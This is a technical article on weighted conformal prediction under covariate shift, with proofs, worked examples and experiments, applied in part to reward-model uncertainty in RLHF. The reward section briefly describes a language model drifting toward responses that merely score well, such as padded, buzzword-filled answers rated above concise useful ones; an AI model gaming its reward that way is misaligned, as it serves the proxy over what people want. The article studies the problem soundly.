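# Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift, and why it fails when the relation between inputs and rewards changes

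## What does conformal prediction guarantee, and what kinds of shift can break it?

Conformal prediction turns a model's single prediction into a set of answers that contains the true one at a rate the user chooses in advance, such as 90%. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed the method in the late 1990s. It works with any predictive model, from a straight line to a neural network, and assumes nothing about the shape of the data's distribution, but it does assume that new cases resemble the ones used to calibrate it. Much of the recent research is about what happens when they don't.

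### The split procedure

Most practitioners use split conformal prediction, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) traces back to 2002. In the procedure below, X is the input and Y is the label, which may be a category or a number.

1. Fit a model f on one part of the labelled data, then leave it alone.
2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that grows as label y fits input x worse according to the model. For numerical labels the simplest choice is the absolute error |y − f(x)|.
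3. Compute the scores of n labelled cases that played no part in the fitting. These cases form the calibration set.
4. Pick a tolerated error rate α (0.1 for 90% coverage), sort the n scores, and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. For a new input x, return every label y whose score s(x, y) is at or below q.

Suppose a model predicts monthly rents and the calibration set holds 99 flats, so k = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 140 euros, the interval for every new flat is the model's prediction plus or minus 140 euros. With only 8 flats, k would be 9 but there is no ninth score, so the convention is to set q to infinity, and the interval then includes every possible rent. A finite threshold at the 90% level requires at least nine calibration cases.

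Other scores give sets with different shapes. For classifiers, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) uses one minus the model's probability for the true class as the score, so the set holds every class with a high enough probability. For numerical labels, dividing the error by an estimate of the local noise makes the interval wider where the data are noisier.

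### Why the coverage holds

Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true label. The proof assumes only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable, although they are not independent.

Step 1 fixed the model beforehand, so the score is a fixed function, and applying it to exchangeable cases gives exchangeable scores. Adding the new case, with its true but unseen label, to the n calibration cases gives n + 1 scores. If no two are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so the chance that it is among the k smallest is exactly k/(n + 1).

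The new score is at or below the k-th smallest *calibration* score exactly when fewer than k calibration scores lie below it, which means it is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores. Without ties, the set therefore contains the true label with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) by the choice of k. Ties can only increase this probability.

The "+ 1" inside k matters in small samples. With ten calibration cases and a 90% target, omitting it would make the ninth smallest score the threshold, which covers only 9/11 of new cases, or 82%. The formula takes the tenth, which covers 10/11. The calibration cases also need to be held out from training, because fitting tends to shrink a model's errors on its training cases, so their scores would not be comparable with a new one.

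The coverage guarantee holds even if the model is bad. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the model's scores are pure noise, the prediction set is a random selection of labels, just large enough to reach the target coverage rate. The guarantee doesn't limit the size of the sets, so a bad model produces valid sets that aren't useful.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The probability in the theorem, called marginal coverage, is an average over the random draws of both the calibration sample and the new case. The prediction sets do not measure uncertainty specific to each individual, although *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) cites applied papers that present them that way.

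Average coverage can hide much lower coverage for a small group. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) illustrates this with a skin-diagnosis system whose patients are 95% white and 5% black. Overall coverage can be about 90% when coverage is 92% for white patients and 62% for black patients. The paper also reports a milder disparity in real data. On HAM10K, a collection of skin-lesion images, the prediction sets covered ordinary moles more often than promised and every other class, including melanoma, less often.

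For a handful of groups, one can compute a separate threshold from each group's own calibration cases, provided every group has enough of them. For inputs that vary continuously, so that no exact input recurs, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no method can do the equivalent. Suppose a method guaranteed 90% coverage at every input, whatever the distribution. Take any distribution, any input x and any label y, and place a tiny extra probability ε on that exact pair. Under the altered distribution the label at x is always y, so the method must include y there at least 90% of the time. But the probability that n training cases reveal the alteration is at most nε, which can be made arbitrarily small, so the method must also include y at x at least 90% of the time under the original distribution. Since x and y were arbitrary, the same holds for every label at every input, which for numerical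 labels means intervals of infinite length. Extra assumptions, such as smoothness, can get around this result, but the guarantee then depends on those assumptions being true.

The guarantee also averages over possible calibration samples, but a team usually calibrates once and keeps the resulting threshold. If the cases are independent draws and the scores have no ties, the long-run coverage of that threshold follows a Beta distribution with mean close to 1 − α and variance of roughly α(1 − α)/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration cases. At the 90% level, 99 calibration cases give a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, and 999 give just under 1. With 99 cases, a true coverage of 85% would therefore be unlucky but not very surprising. A team that wants protection against an unlucky sample can use a slightly smaller α.

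### Three kinds of shift

The guarantee assumes that calibration cases and new cases come from the same distribution. The calibration cases come from the source distribution, P, and the cases on which we want the guarantee come from the target distribution, Q. When P and Q differ, the new score is no longer equally likely to take any rank, so the proof fails at its first step. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) gives the same warning for a variant that refits the model for every candidate label instead of splitting the data, so the extra computation does not protect against shift.

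How much of the guarantee can be recovered depends on how P and Q differ. Any joint distribution factors as P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X), where P(X) describes how often each input occurs and P(Y|X) describes which labels occur with that input.

**Covariate shift** changes the first factor but not the second. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the standard example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. The cartoons look different from the photographs, but a picture of a cat still has the label "cat".

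Covariate shift can lower average coverage because coverage varies across inputs. Suppose a threshold covers 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones, and the source mixes them 80 to 20. Average coverage is 90%. If the target reverses the mix, coverage falls to 75%, although the individual cases haven't changed. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, measured such a drop on 1,503 recordings of noise from NASA airfoils. They fitted a linear regression on a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter and tested on the rest. They then drew a second test set from the first, favouring inputs with certain values of two of the five variables. Over 5,000 random splits, nominal 90% intervals covered 90.2% of the ordinary test cases and 82.2% of the shifted ones.

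A method with 90% coverage at every input would keep 90% coverage under any covariate shift, as Angelopoulos and colleagues observe, because such a shift only changes how often each input appears. They prove that coverage at every input can't be guaranteed without assumptions. Weighting each calibration score by a likelihood ratio achieves the more modest aim of keeping average coverage under one known shift.

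**Label shift** is defined using the other factorisation, P(Y) · P(X|Y). The label frequencies P(Y) change, while the distribution of inputs for each label, P(X|Y), stays the same. The usual example is a disease that causes symptoms. More people have flu in winter, but its symptoms stay the same. P(Y|X) does change, however. If 80% of people with flu and 10% of everyone else have a cough, the probability that a coughing patient has flu is 30% when 5% of patients have flu, and 77% when 30% do. Because P(X|Y) is unchanged, the new P(Y|X) can be calculated from the new label frequencies.

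**Concept shift** is a change in P(Y|X), so the same input now comes with different labels. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the examples of soft drink names, which vary by region across the United States, and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness, which change over time. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) keeps the term for cases where P(X) stays fixed, while *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) allows P(X) to change as well. The wider usage is more convenient for rewards, since a new kind of situation can easily bring both new inputs and new standards. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* also ranks concept shift as the hardest kind for any method that learns from examples, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in how labels depend on inputs. Even if a threshold covered 90% of labels at every input under the source distribution,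 its coverage could fall far below 90% after concept shift, because the labels for those inputs have changed.

**Overlap** is a separate condition from these definitions. It requires that every kind of input found in the target can also occur in the source. Formally, any set of inputs with probability zero under P must also have probability zero under Q. The example of photographs and cartoons fails this condition because the source contains no cartoons. Even if the labelling rule is stable, there are no calibration scores from cartoons to learn from. A source with a few cartoons would barely satisfy the condition.

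### Rewards as labels

The same setup applies to a learned reward. The input X is a situation or, for a language model, a prompt and a response. The label Y is the reward that the situation or response deserves, or the rating people give it. The predictor is a reward model, and a prediction set for Y is a reward interval.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models to behave as people prefer, uses a reward model. People compare pairs of responses, developers fit the reward model to the comparisons, and the language model learns to produce responses that score highly. *RewardUQ* (2026) sets out the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt p, people prefer response a to response b with probability σ(r(p, a) − r(p, b)), where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If the rewards are equal, people prefer each response half the time.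 If a's reward is higher by 2, they prefer a about 88% of the time. Developers fit the model by choosing the r that makes the recorded choices most likely. The fitted model gives each response a single number, with no margin of error.

Conformal calibration needs observed labels, and comparisons alone never reveal the "true" reward as a quantity. Only differences in reward enter the formula, so adding 5 to every reward changes no predicted choice. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore calibrates on held-out prompt–response pairs that each have a numerical reward. An interval calibrated on human ratings covers human ratings, but whether it also covers the reward a response deserves depends on the raters, and no conformal theorem guarantees it.

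The coverage theorem of Pan and colleagues uses the same rank argument, and it assumes that the calibration pairs and the new response are exchangeable. This is a strong assumption because using the reward model in training itself produces a shift. By their account, as the language model learns, it drifts towards responses unlike any in the reward model's data, and fastest towards those that happen to score well. In their example, a prompt asks for a brief, practical tip. A concise and useful answer scores 8.0, while a wordy one padded with bold type and buzzwords scores 20.0.

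An agent that learned its reward from everyday situations faces some kind of shift when it meets a novel situation that nobody rated. A guarantee calibrated on the familiar situations may not hold there.

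## How does weighting by the likelihood ratio restore coverage?

Under a pure covariate shift, new situations arrive in a different mix, but each one still deserves the same reward as before. The calibration set then contains the right kinds of scores in the wrong proportions. Tibshirani and colleagues correct the proportions by weighting each calibration score by how common its input is in the target relative to the calibration data. The rest of the split procedure is almost unchanged.

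The correction uses the likelihood ratio w(x), the density of input x under the target distribution Q divided by its density under the source distribution P. If an input is four times as common in the target as in the source, w(x) is 4. Statisticians have long used ratios like this to correct averages. For example, a pollster whose sample has half the proper share of young voters counts each of them twice. As far as Tibshirani and colleagues knew, they were the first to use the idea to correct distribution-free prediction intervals. Their theorem assumes w is known, although practitioners usually have to estimate it.

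### The weighted procedure

Weighted conformal prediction takes the model f, the score s and the n calibration scores from the first three steps of the ordinary split procedure. For a new input x, it then continues as follows.

1. Add up the likelihood ratios of the calibration inputs and the new input: T = w(X_1) + … + w(X_n) + w(x).
2. Give calibration case i the weight p_i(x) = w(X_i)/T, and give the new case the weight p_{n+1}(x) = w(x)/T. The n + 1 weights sum to 1.
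3. Place each calibration case's weight at its score, and place the new case's weight at infinity.
4. Take as the threshold q(x) the smallest number t for which the weights at or below t sum to at least 1 − α. This is the weighted quantile. If no finite t is large enough, q(x) is infinite.
5. Return every label y whose score s(x, y) is at or below q(x).

The new case's weight is assigned to a score of infinity because its label, and therefore its score, is unknown, and infinity is the most cautious value to assume. The "+ 1" inside k serves the same purpose in the ordinary procedure. If w is the same for every input, all the weights equal 1/(n + 1) and the threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, as in the ordinary procedure.

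When the likelihood ratio w varies across inputs, the threshold depends on the new input x, but only through w(x). A higher ratio puts more weight at infinity, so the threshold is at least as high as for inputs with lower ratios, and it can be infinite. At the 90% level, the threshold is finite only if the calibration cases' ratios sum to at least nine times w(x). Nine calibration cases, which are enough when all the ratios are equal, may therefore not be enough here. It may take many more if x is rare in the source and common in the target.

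Only the relative sizes of the ratios matter. Multiplying w by any constant multiplies the numerator and denominator of each p_i(x) by that constant, so the weights don't change. This is useful because people often know a ratio only up to a constant. For example, someone may know that the target favours prompts in proportion to their length without knowing the average length, which they would need to compute the exact ratio.

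### An example with two tasks

Suppose a reward model rates responses to two tasks, A and B, and the nonconformity score is its absolute error in points. Task A makes up 80% of the source and 20% of the target, and task B makes up the rest of each. The likelihood ratios are therefore w(A) = 20/80 = 0.25 and w(B) = 80/20 = 4.

The calibration set has 100 cases in the source proportions, 80 from task A and 20 from task B. The errors are evenly spaced from 0.025 to 2 on task A and from 0.5 to 10 on task B. The model is much worse at task B, which becomes common after the shift.

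At the 90% level, the ordinary procedure uses the 91st smallest error as its threshold. The 91 smallest errors are the 80 A errors and the 11 smallest B errors, so the threshold is 5.5. If new errors are spread evenly over the same ranges, this threshold covers every A case and 55% of B cases. It therefore covers 91% of source cases but only 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 55% = 64% of target cases.

For a new B input, the calibration ratios sum to 80 × 0.25 + 20 × 4 = 100 and the new input adds 4, so T = 104. The ratios of the calibration cases with errors at or below the threshold must sum to at least 0.9 × 104 = 93.6. The A cases contribute 20 and each B case contributes 4, so 18 B cases bring the sum to only 92 and a 19th brings it to 96. The threshold is therefore the 19th smallest B error, 9.5. For a new A input, T is 100.25 and the required sum is 90.225, so 18 B cases are enough and the threshold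 is 9.0.

The weighted thresholds cover all A cases and 95% of B cases, which is 96% of the target cases. The last row of the table shows the result if the developers instead calibrated each task separately, with 80 cases for A and 20 for B.

| Procedure | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Coverage of A | Coverage of B | Coverage of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 5.5 | 5.5 | 100% | 55% | 64% |
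| Weighted | 9.0 | 9.5 | 100% | 95% | 96% |
| Separate thresholds | 1.825 | 9.5 | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Weighting restores average coverage, but it gives A inputs an interval of plus or minus 9 points when the model's error on A never exceeds 2. With only two tasks and enough cases of each, a separate threshold for each task is better because it gives much shorter intervals for A and works for any mix of the two tasks, so nobody needs to know w. Weighting is more useful when inputs vary continuously and don't fall into a few groups that each have their own calibration cases. A score that divides each error by its typical size would also shorten the A intervals.

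Coverage is 96% instead of the promised 90% partly because each B case carries almost 4% of the total weight, so the running total climbs in large steps. For a B input, it rises from 88.5% at the 18th B error to 92.3% at the 19th, and the procedure has to use the 19th to reach 90%. The rest of the overshoot comes from the even spacing of the errors. In random samples of 20 errors between 0 and 10, the 19th smallest averages about 9.05, not 9.5, which would lower coverage of the target to about 92%.

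*Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (Li, 2026) proves that a randomised version of the procedure has coverage of exactly 1 − α. This version draws a random number to decide whether to include labels within the last step. For a B input in the example, it would use a threshold of 9.0 with probability 0.6 and 9.5 with probability 0.4. Most people would rather accept some extra coverage than have the interval for a given response depend on a random draw.

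The threshold rose here because the target contains more of the task on which the model does badly. It can also fall, as Angelopoulos and Bates point out. If the target had contained more of task A, the ordinary threshold would have been higher than necessary, and weighting would have shortened the intervals.

One number per task is enough only if the mix of prompts and responses within each task stays the same. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a similar simplification for a case where ancestry influences a person's genes, which influence life expectancy. If only the ancestry mix changes, the likelihood ratio for ancestry and genes equals the ratio for ancestry alone, because the distribution of genes given ancestry cancels from the numerator and denominator. This avoids having to compare two distributions over thousands of genetic measurements, which would be far harder.

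### Weighted exchangeability

Under covariate shift, the new score is no longer equally likely to have every rank. In the two-task example, the new case is probably a B case, and B cases tend to have large errors. But if we know w, we can still compute the probability of each rank, which is enough to restore coverage.

Tibshirani and colleagues call the cases Z_1, …, Z_{n+1} *weighted exchangeable* if their joint density has the form

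f(z_1, …, z_{n+1}) = w_1(z_1) · … · w_{n+1}(z_{n+1}) · g(z_1, …, z_{n+1}),

where g has the same value however its inputs are ordered. Anything that depends on which case came in which position is in the functions w_1 to w_{n+1}. If all of them equal 1, only g is left and the cases are exchangeable in the ordinary sense.

Independent draws from different distributions fit the definition if the overlap condition holds with the first distribution as the source. Each w_i is then the likelihood ratio of the i-th distribution to the first. Like ordinary exchangeability, the definition also allows dependent draws.

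For covariate shift, write P(x) and Q(x) for the densities of the inputs, and P(y|x) for the density of the labels given the input, which is the same in the source and the target. The n calibration cases come from the source and the last case comes from the target, so the joint density is

P(x_1)P(y_1|x_1) · … · P(x_n)P(y_n|x_n) · Q(x_{n+1})P(y_{n+1}|x_{n+1}).

By definition Q(x) = w(x)P(x). Substituting this in the last factor gives

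w(x_{n+1}) · G, where G = P(x_1)P(y_1|x_1) · … · P(x_{n+1})P(y_{n+1}|x_{n+1}).

G is symmetric in all n + 1 cases, so it can serve as g. The weight function is 1 for each calibration case and w(x) for the new case. This step requires P(y|x) to be the same in both distributions. The likelihood ratio between target and source for an input and its label is then Q(x)P(y|x) / (P(x)P(y|x)), which reduces to w(x) because P(y|x) cancels. If the target had a different label distribution Q(y|x), the ratio would be w(x) · Q(y|x)/P(y|x), and no function of x alone could equal it.

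### The proof

If the n calibration cases and the new case, with its true label, are shuffled together in a bag, an observer can see all n + 1 cases but not which one is new. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (Barber and Tibshirani, 2025) builds a general theory around this idea, in which different conformal methods correspond to different partial information about the data.

How likely is it that case j is the new one? There are n! orderings of the bag that put case j last, and each has density w(x_j) · G. The orderings that put any other case k last have density w(x_k) · G. So the probability is

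n! · w(x_j) · G / (n! · w(x_1) · G + … + n! · w(x_{n+1}) · G) = w(x_j) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_{n+1})).

The factor G cancels here, so the procedure doesn't require knowing how labels depend on inputs. The remaining probabilities are exactly the procedure's weights p_j(x), which don't depend on the labels.

In the two-task example, suppose the new case is from task B. The bag then holds 80 A cases and 21 B cases. Each B case has probability 4/104, or 3.8%, of being the new one, and each A case has probability 0.25/104, or 0.24%. Without the shift, each case would have probability 1/101, or just under 1%.

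Given the contents of the bag, the new score is therefore a random draw from the n + 1 scores with these probabilities. The scores at or below the weighted 1 − α quantile of all n + 1 scores have, by definition, a total weight of at least 1 − α, so the new score is among them with at least that probability.

The new score is unknown, so the procedure can't compute this quantile and instead puts that score's weight at infinity. This doesn't change whether the true label is in the prediction set. If a score lies above a quantile, moving it to any other value above the quantile leaves the quantile unchanged. So the new score is above the quantile computed with its real value exactly when it is above the one computed with infinity. The true label is therefore in the set exactly when the new score is at or below the quantile of all n + 1 scores. This has probability at least 1 − α for every bag,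 and so also on average over bags.

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) describes the ordinary version of this argument as an inverted permutation test. A permutation test measures how extreme the data look compared with their reorderings, and exchangeability justifies counting all reorderings equally. Under a known covariate shift, some reorderings are more probable than others, and the weights determine their relative probabilities.

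The argument works for any weighted exchangeable data, but the computation isn't always this simple. If every case had its own weight function, the probabilities would involve a sum over all orderings of the bag, and even 20 cases have more than two quintillion orderings. Under covariate shift, only the last position's weight function matters, so the sum reduces to n + 1 terms.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a version of the coverage guarantee for any shift, provided the likelihood ratio between target and source, for inputs and labels together, is known up to a constant. The weights may then depend on the candidate label y. They regard covariate shift and label shift as the main cases where the method is practical. The ratio depends only on the input under covariate shift and only on the label under label shift, so it can be estimated without knowing how inputs and labels are related.

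### What the theorem promises

The guarantee requires independent cases (or at least weighted exchangeable ones), overlap, an unchanged P(Y|X) and the correct w. It doesn't require a bounded ratio or any assumptions about the quality of the model or the shape of the distributions.

The weighted theorem, unlike the ordinary one, gives no general upper limit on coverage. Tibshirani and colleagues explain that such a limit would need conditions on the weights, because a single case may carry much of the total weight. In the two-task example, the steps were about 4 percentage points, but with more extreme ratios they could be 20 or 50 points.

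The coverage is still an average, now over the target distribution, and it holds only for the target used to compute w. If the mix of tasks changed again, to half A and half B, the ratios would be 0.625 and 2.5, and every threshold would need recomputing. As with the ordinary guarantee, average coverage can be high even when coverage of a rare task is poor.

Tibshirani and colleagues show that weighting can give coverage close to a single input if the target is chosen to be a small region around it. Calibration cases near the input then get more weight, and the intervals cover the stated share of cases drawn from that region. The guarantee holds only for that region, so another input needs its own weights and intervals. The method therefore doesn't produce a single rule that has good coverage everywhere. Such a rule would come close to the kind of guarantee that Angelopoulos and colleagues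 prove impossible.

### The airfoil experiment

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the procedure on the same 1,503 NASA airfoil recordings where the ordinary intervals had lost coverage. The label is the sound level, and the five inputs are the logarithm of the sound's frequency, the airfoil's angle, its length, the air speed, and the logarithm of a thickness measured on one side of the airfoil.

In each of the 5,000 trials, they created the shift by drawing recordings from the test half, with replacement, until they had a quarter as many. The probability of drawing a recording was proportional to

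w(x) = exp(−x_1 + x_5),

where x_1 is the log frequency and x_5 is the log thickness. Lowering the first by one unit, or raising the second by one, makes a recording about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn. Statisticians call this an exponential tilt. The spread of the sound levels varies with both variables, so a tilt along them can be expected to change how often a fixed-width interval succeeds.

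The table sets the results with weighting beside the two unweighted ones.

| Test cases | Calibration | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Not shifted | Unweighted | 90.2% |
| Shifted | Unweighted | 82.2% |
| Shifted | True weights | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Estimated weights | 91.0% |

The true weights come from the formula for the tilt. To estimate the weights, Tibshirani and colleagues trained a classifier to tell calibration inputs from shifted ones. Both kinds of classifier they tried gave 91.0% coverage. Coverage varied more from trial to trial with weighting than it had without the shift, because the weighted cases carry about as much information as a smaller number of equally weighted ones.

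Weighting therefore recovered the 8 points of coverage lost to the shift. The result matches the theorem, as expected, because the experiment was built to satisfy the theorem's assumptions almost exactly. They are not met exactly because the theorem concerns independent draws from two distributions, and here all cases come from one finite collection. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) notes, for a similar set of tests, that the formula gives the exact ratio between the tilted and untilted versions of the whole collection, but only approximately the ratio between the particular samples.

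In those newer tests, the effect of a tilt depends strongly on its direction. Pournaderi used 20,640 records of California house prices and 45,730 records of protein structures, fitted a model more flexible than linear regression, and calibrated 90% intervals on 500 cases. The figures below are averages over 100 repetitions.

| Data and direction of the tilt | Unweighted coverage | Coverage with true weights |
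|---|---|---|
| Houses, random direction | 82.0% | 92.2% |
| Houses, towards high-income districts | 95.9% | 90.8% |
| Proteins, random direction | 92.7% | 91.3% |
| Proteins, along the first variable | 86.5% | 92.4% |

The model's errors were smaller in high-income districts, so the unweighted intervals there were wider than necessary. Weighting cut their median length by about 30%, from 0.75 to 0.52 on a logarithmic price scale, but it also gave infinite intervals for 9% of the houses. On the protein data, the random tilt barely changed the distribution of the errors, so ignoring it did no harm. A large change in the inputs therefore ruins coverage only if it makes inputs with larger errors more common.

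The airfoil data are still commonly used for testing. *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (2026) follows the same procedure with several strengths of tilt, and adds data on concrete and Facebook comments. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) tilts the airfoil data more steeply and in the opposite direction. The task is to select loud recordings while limiting the share of selections that are wrong. Two weighted procedures stayed within that limit, while unweighted ones exceeded it.

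### Why the experiment cannot test concept shift

Every shifted case in the airfoil experiment is a copy of an original recording and keeps the sound level that NASA measured. The chance of drawing a recording depended only on its inputs, so loud and quiet recordings with the same inputs were equally likely to be drawn. The tilt therefore left P(Y|X) unchanged, and this holds for a tilt of any strength or direction.

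The design also guarantees overlap, since every shifted input comes from the same collection as the calibration inputs, and the experimenters know the correct ratio because they chose it. Because the experiment builds in all of the theorem's assumptions, it can show that the procedure works when they are true, but not how often they are true of shifts that nobody designed.

*Robust Validation* (2020) makes the related criticism that the standard practice of splitting data at random artificially enforces exchangeability. Its first experiment tilts nine regression datasets along the direction in which their inputs vary most. Ordinary 95% intervals often covered less than 95% of outcomes, even when the tilt was small. This experiment also changes only the distribution of X, as the paper says before turning to more realistic shifts.

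To test concept shift, an experimenter would need labels that differ for the same inputs. They could collect new labels, for example by recording the same airfoils at the same settings in a wind tunnel with different acoustics. They could also create a concept shift from the old recordings by favouring those that were louder than the regression predicted. The same inputs would then tend to have louder labels, and the likelihood ratio between target and source would depend on y as well as x, so weights computed from the inputs alone would miss part of the change.

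## What does weighting cost, and what if the likelihood ratio is unknown?

Weighting keeps average coverage at the promised level under a known covariate shift, but a weighted calibration set carries less information than an unweighted one of the same size. Coverage therefore varies more from one calibration sample to the next, and some inputs get an interval that contains every possible label. Most people also have to estimate the likelihood ratio, in which case the exact guarantee no longer holds.

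### How many cases a weighted sample is worth

In the two-task example, the developers could discard calibration cases instead of weighting them. If they kept all 20 B cases and each A case with probability 1/16, they would have about 5 A cases left, and the result would amount to an ordinary sample of about 25 from the target. Weighting does a little better because it also uses the other 75 A cases. The gain is small because task B makes up 80% of the target and there are still only 20 B cases.

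The effective sample size puts a number on the loss. Tibshirani and colleagues take this formula from earlier work on covariate shift:

n_eff = (w(X_1) + … + w(X_n))² / (w(X_1)² + … + w(X_n)²).

n_eff ranges from 1, when a single case has all the weight, to n, when all the ratios are equal. In the two-task example, the ratios sum to 100 and their squares sum to 80 × 0.0625 + 20 × 16 = 325, so n_eff is 10,000/325. The 100 calibration cases are worth about 31 equally weighted ones.

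The formula is a rule of thumb, and Tibshirani and colleagues checked it in their airfoil experiment. They ran ordinary conformal prediction on unshifted test cases, using only n_eff calibration cases. Its coverage varied from trial to trial almost exactly as much as the weighted procedure's coverage did under the shift.

Since w averages 1 over the source, the ratios of a large calibration set sum to about n, and n_eff is close to n/(1 + χ²). Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between target and source, the source average of (w(x) − 1)². It is 0 without a shift and 2.25 in the two-task example. Because the deviations from 1 are squared, a few very large ratios can make n_eff much smaller than n.

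### When the interval becomes infinite

Ying, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Informativeness of Weighted Conformal Prediction* that an interval is infinite exactly when the new case's weight, w(x)/T, exceeds α.

Suppose the developers had only 10 calibration cases, 8 from task A and 2 from task B. Their ratios sum to 10. A new A input adds 0.25 and has 2.4% of the total weight, which is under 10%, so its interval at the 90% level is finite. A new B input adds 4 and has 29%, so every B input gets an infinite interval. For a finite interval, the calibration ratios must sum to at least nine times w(x). Since they average about 1, the developers would need about 36 calibration cases for task B, and about 900 for an input that is 100 times as common in the target as in the source.

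Infinite intervals always contain the label, so they raise average coverage and can hide poor coverage among the finite intervals. If a share f of the intervals is finite, with coverage c, overall coverage is (1 − f) + f × c. The theorem therefore only ensures that c is at least 1 − α/f. At the 90% level, if half the intervals are infinite, the finite ones may cover as few as 80% of their labels. If 80% are infinite, the finite ones may cover only 50%.

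Ying and colleagues show this in a simulation where source and target inputs both follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 3. They varied the distance between the two means from 0 to 6 and used 10, 50 or 100 calibration cases. Average coverage stayed above 90% throughout. But infinite intervals became more common as the overlap shrank, and coverage among the finite intervals fell below 90%, most of all in the small samples. Average coverage alone is therefore a poor measure of how well weighting works, and they recommend reporting the share of finite intervals and their coverage instead. For a fixed shift, the share of finite intervals approaches 100% as the number of calibration cases grows, unless the ratios are extremely variable.

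A team with labelled data from several sources can instead use the method of Ying and colleagues, which selects a few sources that together cover most of the target, builds an interval from each, and keeps only the labels that all the intervals contain. The result is finite as long as one source has good overlap with the target. To preserve the guarantee, the method has to split the tolerated error rate α among the selected sources, so each interval is wider than it would be alone.

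Where overlap fails completely, w(x) is infinite and the new case gets all the weight. Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, observe that coverage holds even then, since an infinite interval always contains the label. A classifier calibrated only on photographs would return every class for every cartoon. These sets are valid but useless, and producing them requires knowing that the ratio is infinite for cartoons. If an estimate gave cartoons a moderate ratio, the classifier would return small sets that no calibration case supports.

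### Coverage for one calibration sample

With 100 unweighted cases at the 90% level, coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points between calibration samples. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, derives the variance with weights. For large n it is approximately

(α²(1 + χ²) + (1 − 2α) × M) / n,

where M is the average over the target of a quantity that equals w(x) when the prediction set misses the label and 0 when it doesn't.

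If misses are equally common at high and low ratios, M is α(1 + χ²) and the variance becomes α(1 − α)(1 + χ²)/n, which is the ordinary variance with the effective sample size in place of n. In the two-task example, this formula would give a standard deviation of 5.4 points. But the model makes its large errors on task B, which has the high ratio. Every miss is a B case, so M is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 and the standard deviation rises to 5.9 points. Using the effective sample size therefore slightly understates the standard deviation when the model does worst on the inputs that the shift makes more common.

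Pournaderi simulated exponential tilts of several strengths with 2,000 calibration cases and a 95% target. The weighted threshold's coverage was below the target for about half the samples. As in the unweighted case, the remedy is to raise the target to 1 − α + γ for some margin γ.

How large should γ be? Suppose the threshold turns out too low. Then it lies below the score that would cover exactly 1 − α of the target, which is a fixed number, although nobody knows it. The weighted share of calibration scores below this fixed number must then be at least 1 − α + γ, when it should be about 1 − α. The question has become how far a weighted average can stray from its expected value, and standard inequalities bound the probability of that. The resulting bound has the form

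The probability that coverage falls below 1 − α is at most exp(−nγ² / (2σ² + smaller terms)), where σ² = α²(1 + χ²) + (1 − 2α) × α × R.

R is the average likelihood ratio over the fraction α of the target distribution where the ratio is largest. Earlier bounds used the largest ratio anywhere.

In Pournaderi's example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the source, the target contains an extra 1% of it, and α is 5%. The ratio is about 21 in the subgroup and 0.99 elsewhere. A bound based on the maximum ratio effectively divides the calibration set's size by 21, even though the shift affects only 1% of the target. The chi-squared divergence is 0.2, R is 5.2, and σ² is 0.24, compared with a σ² of 1.0 if one knows only the maximum. With 2,000 calibration cases, the formula gives a margin of 2.8 points, so a team that sets the threshold at the 97.8% level has at least 95% coverage for 95% of calibration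 samples. If the team knows only the maximum, the formula gives 5.8 points, which would put the level above 100%, so the prediction set would have to include every label.

A better rule for choosing the threshold can't reduce the margin indefinitely. Pournaderi proves a lower bound that holds for any such rule and any covariate shift, once n is large enough. For some distribution of scores, coverage misses its target by at least 0.18 × √((1 + χ²)α(1 − α)/n), in one direction or the other, with probability at least 1/4. The dependence on the chi-squared divergence χ² therefore comes from the shift itself, not from weighting. It remains open whether another method could avoid the additional dependence on R.

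### Estimating the ratio

Sometimes the ratio is known by design. Lei and Candès predict how a patient would respond to a treatment, using the patients who received it as the source and all patients as the target. In a randomised trial, the researchers chose the probability e(x) that a patient with characteristics x receives the treatment. The ratio is proportional to 1/e(x). If older patients had a 25% chance of treatment and younger ones 50%, each treated older patient gets twice the weight of a treated younger one.

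Most shifts have no designer, so people have to estimate w from source inputs and unlabelled target inputs. A common way, as in the airfoil experiment, is to train a classifier to tell the two apart. Let C = 1 for target inputs and C = 0 for source inputs. By Bayes' rule,

P(C = 1 | x) / P(C = 0 | x) = (P(C = 1) / P(C = 0)) × Q(x)/P(x).

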